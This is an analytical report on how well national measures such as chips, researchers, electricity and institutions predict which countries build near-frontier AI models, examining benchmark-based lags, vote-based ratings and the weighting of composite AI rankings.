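# How robust are the cross-national predictors used to forecast where advanced AI will emerge?

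## What do forecasts of where advanced AI will emerge rest on?

Forecasts of where advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will emerge predict which countries' companies and laboratories will build frontier or near-frontier AI models in the coming years. The frontier is the capability of the best models available at a given date, and a near-frontier model trails it by a stated lag, usually some months. Developers in the United States and China currently lead, and most of the debate is about who might join them. Forecasters usually rely on national statistics: how many AI chips and researchers a country has, how much electricity, and how well its government and capital markets work. Whether those statistics deserve the weight governments give them is an empirical question, similar to the one economists faced when they tried to explain why some countries grow faster than others.

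### Who makes the forecasts, and for which decisions

Export rules depend on these forecasts most openly. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses sensitive exports, based the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on the reasoning that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, so a government that controls where the chips go can influence where such models appear. The agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded most of it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule still focuses on chips. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and it covers data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered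 in China.

Governments also use these predictors to guide public investment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, tracks national AI projects. Infrastructure, such as data centres, made up 80 per cent of them in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months. Governments that spend this way are betting that computing capacity is what they lack.

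Forecasts also shape alliances, usually by predicting what countries will be unable to do alone. Brookings (2026), another Washington think tank, judged that almost no country could control every layer of AI technology and recommended partnerships instead. After a US directive in June 2026 led a leading developer to withdraw its most advanced models worldwide, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly concluded in *Sovereign by necessity* that most states cannot train models at the leaders' pace and should negotiate guarantees of access.

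Three examples show how much such forecasts can differ. In 2026 the consulting firm BCG scored the United States, China and a group of "middle powers" on 19 variables under six headings: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. The United States came out ahead, with China closing the gap on compute and the European Union the strongest of the rest. The scores describe relative strength today, but BCG also uses them to gauge the middle powers' potential, which is a claim about the future.

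In the second example, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) claims that mid-sized economies could build frontier models if they pooled their resources, though none could do so alone. The paper measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. By its count, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 of these in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The claim therefore depends heavily on capacity that governments have planned but not yet built.

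The third, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), concerns only Europe. It found Europe's best models 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones and expected the region's gap in computing infrastructure to stay constant or widen. Maximilian Negele also co-wrote the proposal for a coalition, and the two works give almost identical shares of world compute (about 75 per cent for the United States, 14 or 15 for China and 5 for the EU), so they hardly count as independent evidence. The proposal reaches a hopeful conclusion from much the same numbers because it assumes a large change of policy, while the gloomy conclusion of the 2025 report comes from projecting the present course.

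### Four families of predictors

A predictor here is a national measure that forecasters use to anticipate whether or how soon a country's developers will reach a given capability. Most predictors in use fall into four groups: compute, talent, energy and institutions.

Compute, the computing capacity of AI chips, has the most direct argument behind it. Training a model means using large quantities of data to adjust its numerical parameters, and the largest models need enormous numbers of calculations. Abecassis and colleagues add that the cost of running a finished model rises with the number of users, so small countries face small bills, while training is a single large expense however many people use the model. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. A country that cannot raise the money cannot train a frontier model,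 however modest its needs. But they also note that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the leading models while spending less.

Talent might explain why countries with similar numbers of chips get different results. Negele and colleagues argue that it matters because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and because very large training runs are hard to manage. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant compute and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to American laboratories long ago, so it counts the researchers a coalition of those countries might attract, many more than it has now.

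Some forecasts use energy as a predictor because chips need power. Negele and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres could need about 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's entire generating capacity, and they report that industrial electricity in the EU cost 158 per cent more than in the United States in 2023. BCG measures energy by the price of electricity and the wait to connect a new data centre to the grid. Electricity seems able to improve a model only by running chips, so a comparison of countries with equal compute may show no effect of energy, even if cheap power is the reason some of them could install so many chips.

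Institutions are the most loosely defined family of predictors, covering capital markets, permits, regulation, state support and a country's standing under other countries' export rules. Negele and colleagues stress patient capital, because a developer pays for training before it earns anything from the model. EU pension assets came to about 32 per cent of GDP in 2022, against 142 per cent in the United States. Public consent may matter too. *AI's Economic Winners*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, points to American states that have pushed back on new data centres. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) offers a historical precedent, attributing the early American lead in computerised weather forecasting to a young computer industry, willing public institutions and a near monopoly of scientific talent. The United States had all three at once, so this case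 cannot show how much each contributed.

### A regression with five countries

The usual way to separate such contributions is a cross-country regression, which fits an equation to data on many countries. An example with five invented countries shows how it works. The outcome is how many months each country's best model is behind the frontier.

| Country | Compute (hundred thousand H100-equivalents) | Talent (thousand AI researchers) | Lag (months) |
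|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Start with compute as the only predictor. The usual method, least squares, picks the straight line that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Here that line is:

lag = 24.6 − 4.2 × compute

The coefficient of −4.2 means that, among these countries, each additional 100,000 H100-equivalents goes with a lag about four months shorter. The line is not exact. It predicts a lag of 7.8 months for Country D, where the true figure is 1, and 3.6 months for Country E, where the true figure is 9.

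These misses are used to calculate the standard error, which estimates how far the coefficient would typically be from its true value through chance alone. Here it is 1.7. In large samples, analysts commonly treat values within two standard errors of the estimate as plausible, but with five countries the range should be wider.

Now add talent as a second predictor. Analysts call a variable that they add for this purpose a control variable, because it lets them compare countries as if they all had the same amount of it. The new equation is:

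lag = 27 − 1.0 × compute − 4.0 × talent

Adding talent to the equation shrinks the coefficient on compute from −4.2 to −1.0 and raises its standard error from 1.7 to 2.0, although the data are the same. Countries with more chips also tend to have more researchers, about 800 more for each additional 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the coefficient on compute reflected both when talent was left out. In absolute terms, the original 4.2 is the sum of 1.0 for compute itself and 0.8 × 4.0 for the researchers who come with it. The standard error grows because the two predictors move together (collinearity), which leaves few cases where one is high and the other low.

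### Correlation, cause and forecast

Writers on national AI prospects often run three questions together, and the invented countries give a different answer to each.

Compute correlates with success among the five countries. Those with more chips generally have shorter lags, and no control variable changes that fact.

It is harder to tell whether compute causes success. If Country E bought another 100,000 chips, the first equation would predict a gain of 4.2 months and the second a gain of one. The table's five rows fit several explanations, so choosing between these estimates takes outside knowledge. If researchers move to wherever the chips are, the purchase also brings in researchers, and 4.2 months is nearer the truth. If companies put their chips where researchers already live, the purchase may bring in few new people, and one month is the better guess. A third factor, such as national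 wealth, could also explain both the chips and the researchers.

A forecast from correlated predictors holds up without settling which one is the cause, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. For a new country with 400,000 H100-equivalents and 4,000 researchers, a mixture much like those in the table, the first equation gives a lag of 7.8 months and the second gives 7.0. For a country that has bought 500,000 H100-equivalents but has only 1,000 researchers, the equations give 3.6 months and 18 months. The forecast can fail badly for a country that tries an unusual route like this, and governments tend to want forecasts about such countries.

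Both equations also describe a single year, while the frontier keeps moving. Negele and colleagues report that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A stock of chips associated with a nine-month lag this year may be associated with a much longer one in two years, so a close fit to past data does not establish that a predictor will work on the next case. A fair test would be out-of-sample, checking an equation against countries or years not used to build it.

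The decisions described earlier need different kinds of evidence. A finance ministry deciding whether to buy chips needs to know whether having more chips causes AI success. A foreign ministry choosing partners needs only a reliable forecast. An export-control agency needs both, since it must guess who would succeed without controls and whether withholding chips would stop them. Its controls may then change the pattern it relied on. BCG describes Chinese developers staying close to American ones despite limited access to the best chips, partly by using more efficient model designs.

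### Building AI and using it

These forecasts concern development, meaning which countries produce advanced models. Adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use those models, is a different outcome with different predictors. CFR calls adoption "fairly independent" of development. It cites Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, in which the United States, home to the leading developers, ranked twenty-fourth in the share of people using generative AI, while the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the highest.

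Adoption and development differ partly because analysts usually measure adoption per person, so a small rich country can come first, but development depends on totals, which is why BCG does not adjust most of its figures for population. Revenue also links the two less closely than it seems to. Users pay for the next round of training, but an American company can collect that money from anywhere, so high usage in Singapore need not finance a model built there.

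CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries far from the frontier, rapid adoption of AI can matter more than technological independence. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, most countries with model projects already take a middle course by adapting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to local languages and needs.

Adoption data cover many countries, which makes them attractive to statisticians. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares use of Anthropic's Claude models in 114 countries with each country's exposure, meaning how far its jobs consist of tasks that AI could speed up. With exposure as the only predictor, its coefficient was 10.6 (standard error 0.5), which corresponds to roughly twelve times the usage per working-age person for each additional 0.10 of exposure. Adding national income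 reduced the coefficient to 3.6 (standard error 1.3), and adding the share of white-collar jobs as well reduced it to 0.06 (standard error 2.0).

Across the 114 countries, exposure alone accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in usage, but it added essentially nothing once income and mix of jobs were taken into account. The separate contribution of compute shrank in a similar way in the invented example. These results do not carry over directly to AI development. The exposure data leave out China, one of the two countries that lead in building the models, because the detailed job statistics were not available.

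## Which countries have reached the frontier, and how much does the answer depend on the measure?

Analysts can compare AI use across more than a hundred countries, but only a handful have developers whose models come close to the best. The number depends on how one scores models, how long a lag one accepts, and sometimes which country one credits with a company's work.

### Seven months behind, on average

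Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that the United States had developed every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The measure behind this finding is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, meaning standard sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch links old tests to new ones through models tested on both. If most models do worse on test B than on test A, B is harder, and a new model that does well on B gets a high score even if nobody ran it on A.

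The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. If s is 0.2 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 155, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 88 per cent on the easier one and 27 per cent on the harder one. Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the scores it has. The scale is arbitrary, and it puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at exactly 150.

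Analysts express a gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. The top score rises in jumps as new models are released, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, its nearest American match would have been GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months.

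An error of 1.7 points is well within the index's uncertainty, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The intervals for American models extend upwards similarly, which suggests that the errors are partly shared and that the gap between two models can be estimated more precisely than either score. Even so, quoting a lag to a tenth of a month overstates its precision.

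Converting points into time adds another uncertainty, because the result depends on which models are used for the conversion. Epoch also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. It compared those 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Why Stanford's gap looks so much smaller

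The 2026 edition of the annual AI survey from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gives a very different impression. Lynch (2026) wrote in the institute's summary, *Inside the AI Index*, that China appeared to have nearly erased the American lead. As of March 2026, Anthropic's top model was ahead by 2.7 per cent.

That percentage comes from people's votes. On the website Arena, users compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer, and a system borrowed from chess turns the votes into ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that four companies now sit within 25 rating points of each other. In such a system only the difference between two ratings matters, because it determines how often one model should beat the other:

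chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A percentage gap between model ratings has no fixed meaning, because the rating scale has an arbitrary starting point. If the leader has 1,500 points, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the leader should win about 56 per cent of votes. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave that win rate unchanged but shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent.

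Gaps on Epoch's index would look equally reassuring as percentages. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it scored only 4 per cent below the best American model, although it was five months behind. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 16 per cent below GPT-5, which came out almost two and a half years later. A gap can therefore look nearly closed as a percentage and still amount to several months.

Units explain only part of the difference. Arena's voters bring their own questions, many of which any good model can answer, and they may reward a pleasant style. Epoch's index gives most credit for success on hard tests. Stanford's figure also describes a single month, while Epoch's seven months is an average over three years. The benchmark measure is better suited to predicting who can build the most capable models. Votes are a better guide to which models people would be happy to use.

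Lynch also wrote that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. But State of AI, the website of an annual industry report, said in 2026 that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall ranking. Both statements can be true if Chinese models led only for short periods. Lynch's example is DeepSeek-R1, which briefly matched the leading American model in February 2025.

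### How the gap moved during 2026

Measurements from 2026 differ even when they were taken within a few months of each other. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, a month after the date of Stanford's 2.7 per cent figure, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the average gap at 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year, then at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. One reason for the fall was GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). It reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming tasks over many steps, so China had reached the frontier on that measure. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable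 open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier overall.

The best case for parity came in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), it ranked third, three points behind the leader and one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier only weeks before. On this index, therefore, China lagged by only weeks. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

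Results on particular tasks were much less even. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviewed the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot had published for Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so these tallies probably overstate its model's relative performance. In cybersecurity, British and American government testers placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An export-control agency worried about cyberattacks and a ministry interested in office software could therefore reach opposite conclusions about China from the same model.

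The state-owned China Daily reported a record-low gap of around 3 per cent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing pressures that included export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). His figure is a forecast, while most of the others are measurements, so it does not show that China has already lost ground.

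### One, three, six or seven countries

Most of these measures cover only two countries. The usual source for a wider list is Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), which found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026) gives the lag for each country's best model. The last column below shows how many countries a forecaster would call successful if the cut-off were that row's lag.

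| Country | Months behind the frontier | Countries at or within this lag |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 1 |
| China | 5.3 | 2 |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 3 |
| France | 7.0 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 5 |
| Canada | 7.8 | 6 |
| Israel | 11.6 | 7 |

One country is at the frontier, three are within six months of it, six are within eight months, and all seven are within twelve. The theory of AI development gives no reason to prefer a cut-off of six months to one of eight, but moving from six to eight doubles the number of countries counted as successes.

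The count is also sensitive to small errors. If every lag except the American one were a month longer, only the United States would be within six months of the frontier. If those lags were a month shorter, France would join China and South Korea within that range. Forecasters also cannot safely mix sources. Using Epoch's seven-month average for China and Microsoft's figures for everyone else would put South Korea ahead of China, which none of the other measures supports.

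Microsoft's method explains some of the oddities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Exaone 4.0 Just Six Months Behind GPT-5* (2025), Microsoft took Artificial Analysis's results on seven benchmarks and looked for an American model with a similar score. DeepSeek V3.1, from September 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, which gives the 5.3 months. The lag is therefore the age of the matching American model when the other country's model came out, not the time that country will need to catch up with the current leader. The president of LG AI Research, whose Exaone 4.0 gave South Korea its 5.9-month lag, nevertheless took the result to mean that a Korean model at GPT-5's level could appear within six months. That would follow only if Korean developers kept improving as fast as American ones had.

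Scores for smaller countries' models are also less certain. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scores 134.9 on the index, which puts it about eight months behind the first American model to do as well. But its interval goes down to 124.9, a level GPT-4 had already reached in March 2023, which would put the French model more than two years behind.

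### New entrants in 2026

The most notable newcomers since Microsoft's report are companies from South Korea, which was already on the list. Kim (2026) reported in *AAII* in August that Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Solar Pro 4, from Upstage, scored 42. No model from outside the United States and China did better. LG, the company that put South Korea third in 2025, scored only 31 with its newest model, K-Exaone 2.0, the lowest of the four Korean developers Kim listed.

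Scores at this level can change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) reported that Upstage's previous flagship, which Solar Pro 4 replaced after about four months, scored 14. A ranking made in the spring would have missed one of the two strongest models outside the leading pair.

Even so, third place remains well short of the top, with Motif 3 scoring ten points less than Kimi K3 had in July. South Korea's government also ranked the country's developers differently from the index. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reported that the science ministry chose Upstage, SK Telecom and LG for the next round of its national model project and left out Motif, which had scored higher. The ministry will supply the three teams with 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Chips are one of the predictors, so officials are allocating a predictor partly on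 their own judgment of the outcome.

### Who gets the credit for a model

Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Epoch's data from December 2025 assign its Gemini models to both countries. The highest-scoring model in that data was Gemini 3 Pro, so by this coding the United Kingdom had also reached the frontier. Epoch's data from May 2026 list the Gemini models as American only. Microsoft's report used another rule and put Britain 7.7 months behind the frontier. According to KMJournal (2025), that figure was based on Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model also from Google. Britain's lag could therefore be zero or 7.7 months, and it might be longer under a rule that ignored Google's British staff altogether.

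The same problem affects the other common outcome measure, the number of notable models a country produces. Stanford HAI counted 50 for the United States in 2025, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. That is again seven places, with Hong Kong in place of Israel. The chart shows only selected areas, and its counts add up to 89 of that year's 95 notable models. At least six models therefore came from elsewhere, and a country missing from the chart may still have produced one.

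These counts depend a lot on judgement. The list comes from Epoch, whose staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being widely cited. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a joint project can count for several countries. One author at a British institution on an otherwise American team would be enough to give Britain a notable model. Britain has only one, which suggests that Stanford's data did not credit it with DeepMind's main models. In its separate table of companies, Stanford counts DeepMind's research under Google.

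The list also grows after publication. Stanford took its snapshot in February 2026, and Epoch keeps adding old and new models. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reported that South Korea's total was due to rise from five to eight. Four of the eight are LG models from the Exaone family, and five came out of the government's model project. With so few models, an update like this raises a country's count by 60 per cent without anyone building a new one.

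Counts of notable models are also a poor measure of whether a country has reached the frontier. A country could release ten competent models, all a year behind the frontier, and outscore a country with one excellent model. The counts are a better measure of research activity.

### A handful of companies

The national totals come from very few organisations. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together 44 per cent of the total. Four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) released 43 of the country's 50 models, and LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five.

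The frontier itself is narrower still. Epoch AI lists the models that set successive records on its index from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first five, running to mid-2025, all came from OpenAI or Google. Both companies are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so national statistics for those months would be explaining the location of two companies in one region. The lead among the top companies changes quickly, though. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but no other model has held it for much more than three months.

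More companies have come close to the frontier in 2026. Artificial Analysis counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June. One of them was Moonshot, whose arrival gave China a place in the top three. But a threshold of 50 is as arbitrary as a lag of six months, and the rise from two to six in about six weeks reflects how closely the leaders are bunched more than any change in their countries.

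Outside the two leading countries, a country's place at the frontier usually depends on a single company. CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report* (2025) shows that Israel's place rested on one model, Jamba Large 1.7 from AI21 Labs. France's rested on Mistral. If either company had moved abroad, been bought by a foreign rival or stopped training its own models, its country could have dropped off the list with almost the same stock of chips, researchers and power stations. Because so few countries have succeeded, each success, including DeepSeek's, strongly affects the result of any statistical test.

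## What goes into national AI rankings, and do they survive a change of weights?

With so few successes to learn from, analysts rarely estimate how much each predictor matters. Instead, they collect many indicators, decide how much weight to give each, and add them up into a composite index, a single score used to rank countries. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) observe that such rankings help shape national AI strategies and that the weights are open to dispute, especially by countries that rank poorly.

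### From statistics to a score

An index-maker chooses indicators, converts them to a common scale, gives each a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + …

The weights usually sum to 1. Suppose Country F scores 80 out of 100 on research and 30 on compute, while Country G scores 40 and 60. If research has a weight of 0.6 and compute 0.4, F leads by 60 to 48. Swapping the weights puts G ahead by 52 to 50. The order changes when the weight on research falls below about 0.43, and data on F and G alone can't settle whether the weight should be above or below that.

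The common scale matters too. Many index-makers use min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100 and the rest a score in proportion:

rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that private investors put $67.2 billion into American AI companies in 2023 and $7.8 billion into Chinese ones. If the lowest country received $10 million, China would score 12 out of 100 on a linear scale from the lowest country to the highest. China would score 76 if the index-maker took logarithms first, as is common with such lopsided figures.

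### Four rankings and their weights

The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, was the first to rank countries by AI capacity. Its 2023 edition ranked 62 countries on seven dimensions. Research counted for 26 per cent of the score, commercial ventures for 24, talent for 15, development for 14, infrastructure for 11, operating environment (such as regulation) for 6 and government strategy for 4.

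Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries on 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars. Four senior members of the team each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Research and development makes up 29 per cent of the total, the economy 23, infrastructure 17 and policy 11. Education, responsible AI and public opinion have 6 per cent each, and diversity has 3. Users can change all the weights with sliders, and Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page describes the defaults as the team's own assessment.

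In both indices, the weights partly depend on the quality of the data. Tortoise lowers the weight of indicators with many missing values. Stanford's experts thought education and responsible AI were relatively important, but gave each only 2 out of 10 because the data covered some countries much better than others. They limited infrastructure to 6 because they had no figures on data centres. This caution is reasonable in a description, but in a forecast it can reduce the weight of a very important predictor because it is poorly measured.

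Weighting pillars and indicators separately also produces some odd results. An indicator's share of the final score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. The number of notable AI models therefore counts for 3.7 per cent of the final score (12.9 per cent of 28.6 per cent). A country's median internet download speed also counts for 3.7 per cent, and having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, counts for 4.4 per cent. The four experts probably would not have chosen these proportions if asked to compare the three indicators directly.

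BCG sets no explicit weights, but its simple averages still weight variables unequally. It gives the leading country a score of 1 on each variable and averages the variables under each of its six headings. Intellectual property has six variables and energy has two, so each energy variable counts three times as much within its heading as each intellectual property variable. If a reader then averages the six headings, the price of electricity makes up 8.3 per cent of the total and the capability of a country's models 2.8 per cent.

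One choice of indicator can make a large difference to BCG's compute score. Half of the score is total data centre capacity, including facilities that do not run AI, because BCG found no comparable public data on AI computing alone. The other half is a score for access to the best chips, which falls from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 as export controls tighten. China has 31 gigawatts of data centre capacity and the United States more than 50, so China gets about 0.6 for capacity. BCG also cites an estimate that American AI computing power is eight times China's, which would give China 0.125 instead. If China gets 0.5 for access, its compute score is about 0.56 using data centre capacity and 0.31 using AI computing power.

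### Weights from a model

The French development agency, AFD, tries to avoid relying on opinion to set the weights in its index. For *AI Investment Potential Index 2025*, Addo, Melonio and colleagues (2025) counted AI investment deals in each country, including venture capital rounds, other private equity rounds, and mergers and acquisitions of companies based there. They then trained four statistical models to predict that count from national indicators.

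The best performer was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries by a series of questions, such as whether a country publishes more than a certain number of research articles. Addo and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. The forest also gives each indicator an importance score based on how much the predictions rely on it, and Addo and colleagues used these scores as the weights.

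*AIIPI 2026* (Taieb, Zanuso and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 countries and gives the latest weights for its 18 indicators. The number of AI research articles has the largest weight, at 30.7 per cent, followed by government effectiveness at 11.1, data privacy and protection at 6.8, mobile connectivity at 6.4 and population at 6.0. No indicator measures chips, data centres or electricity, though the 2025 edition included access to electricity.

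This is better than asking four experts for weights, because the weights are tied to an outcome. But that outcome is the number of deals, which is very different from the ability to build advanced models. A $2 million start-up investment counts the same as a $2 billion one. If an American company buys a promising British developer, Britain's count goes up even though the developer is now American-owned.

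The article count may also have a large weight partly because the outcome, the number of deals, is a national total, which is higher in big economies. Among the 18 indicators, only articles and population are also totals. The others are rates or scores, such as income per person, that can be as high in Luxembourg as in the United States. A model predicting a total will tend to give more weight to an indicator that reflects both a country's size and its wealth, as the number of articles does.

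Importance scores also carry no sign. They show how much a model relies on an indicator, but not whether a higher value goes with more deals or fewer. Adding the indicators together assumes that more is always better. Taieb and colleagues also treat the indicators as policy levers, recommending that all countries put research and human capital first because research accounts for 30.7 per cent of the model. But the model was built to predict deals, and its weights are not estimates of how many deals a country would gain by publishing more.

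### Inputs, outputs and circularity

A forecaster needs to separate inputs, which a country has before it builds a model, from outputs, which exist only because someone has built one. Many indicators are a mix of the two. Investors fund a start-up before it trains a model and put in more if the model does well. Published research contributes to later models, but successful laboratories also publish a lot of it.

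The table below shows the percentage of each index's weight that falls into each category. The BCG row assumes that the index's six headings count equally. Tortoise's seven dimensions do not separate models from other research and development.

| Index | Models and what people build with them | Research, patents and code | Investment and companies | Talent, compute, policy and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
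| Global AI Index (2023) | – | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (2023 data) | 7 | 27 | 15 | 50 |
| BCG (2026) | 6 | 11 | 17 | 67 |
| AI Investment Potential Index (2026) | 0 | 31 | 0 | 69 |

Circularity is most obvious in the first column, which includes the outcome among the predictors. BCG's six "enablers" of AI supply include intellectual property, and two of the six variables under that heading are a country's share of notable models since 2019 and the average capability of its best models between May 2025 and April 2026. A country's score for the ability to produce excellent models therefore rises when its developers release one, so any association between high scores and the best models is partly built into the index.

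The capability variable does little to separate most countries that have a serious AI developer, whatever its weight. BCG divides each country's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the highest score, and on that scale even a country with a long lag behind the leader gets a similar value. The number of notable models varies far more. Stanford counted 61 for the United States and 15 for China in 2023, so that variable probably brings in most of the direct circularity.

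The third column is less obviously circular, but it may matter more. American start-ups have raised about $380 billion in AI-related venture capital since 2023, according to BCG, and much of that money went to companies that had already shown they could build leading models. BCG also counts top researchers by the institution they work for, so a researcher who moves to a leading laboratory raises the score of the country that already hosts that laboratory.

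Past success can still be a legitimate predictor if it comes before the outcome. Countries near the frontier this year will probably be near it next year, so a forecaster who uses last year's model scores may do well. But that is a persistence forecast, and its success would not be evidence that the chips or researchers in the same index are good predictors.

Rankings that leave out models can also give implausible results. In the agency's 2026 scores, as copied in Suan Digital's *Your next AI bet is a geography problem*, the United States ranks first with 87.7 and Japan second with 86.1. China, home to the strongest developers outside the United States, ranks nineteenth with 77.1, behind Norway, Ireland and Austria.

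### How much the seven dimensions overlap

Campello and colleagues carried out the most direct test of an AI ranking's weights, using the 2023 Global AI Index. They first measured the correlations between the index's seven dimensions across its 62 countries. A correlation of 1 means that two dimensions rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Each dimension's weight is in brackets.

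| Dimension | Infrastructure (0.11) | Operating environment | Talent | Development | Research | Commercial ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating environment (0.06) | 0.54 | | | | | |
| Talent (0.15) | 0.36 | 0.35 | | | | |
| Development (0.14) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.63 | | | |
| Research (0.26) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.85 | | |
| Commercial ventures (0.24) | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.86 | |
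| Government strategy (0.04) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Talent, development, research and commercial ventures all correlate with one another at 0.63 or more, and together they have 79 per cent of the weight. If they mostly reflect one underlying factor, such as the size of a country's AI industry, the index counts that factor four times. Campello and colleagues single out research, which overlaps heavily with other dimensions yet has the largest weight.

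Double counting can make the stated weights misleading. If scores are equally spread out on all seven dimensions, the weights and the correlations between dimensions determine how closely each dimension tracks the total score. Research then has a correlation of 0.96 with the total, commercial ventures 0.91 and development 0.90. Development tracks the total almost as closely as commercial ventures does, with little more than half the weight, because it overlaps with what the other dimensions measure. Infrastructure has nearly the same weight as development but a correlation of only 0.70.

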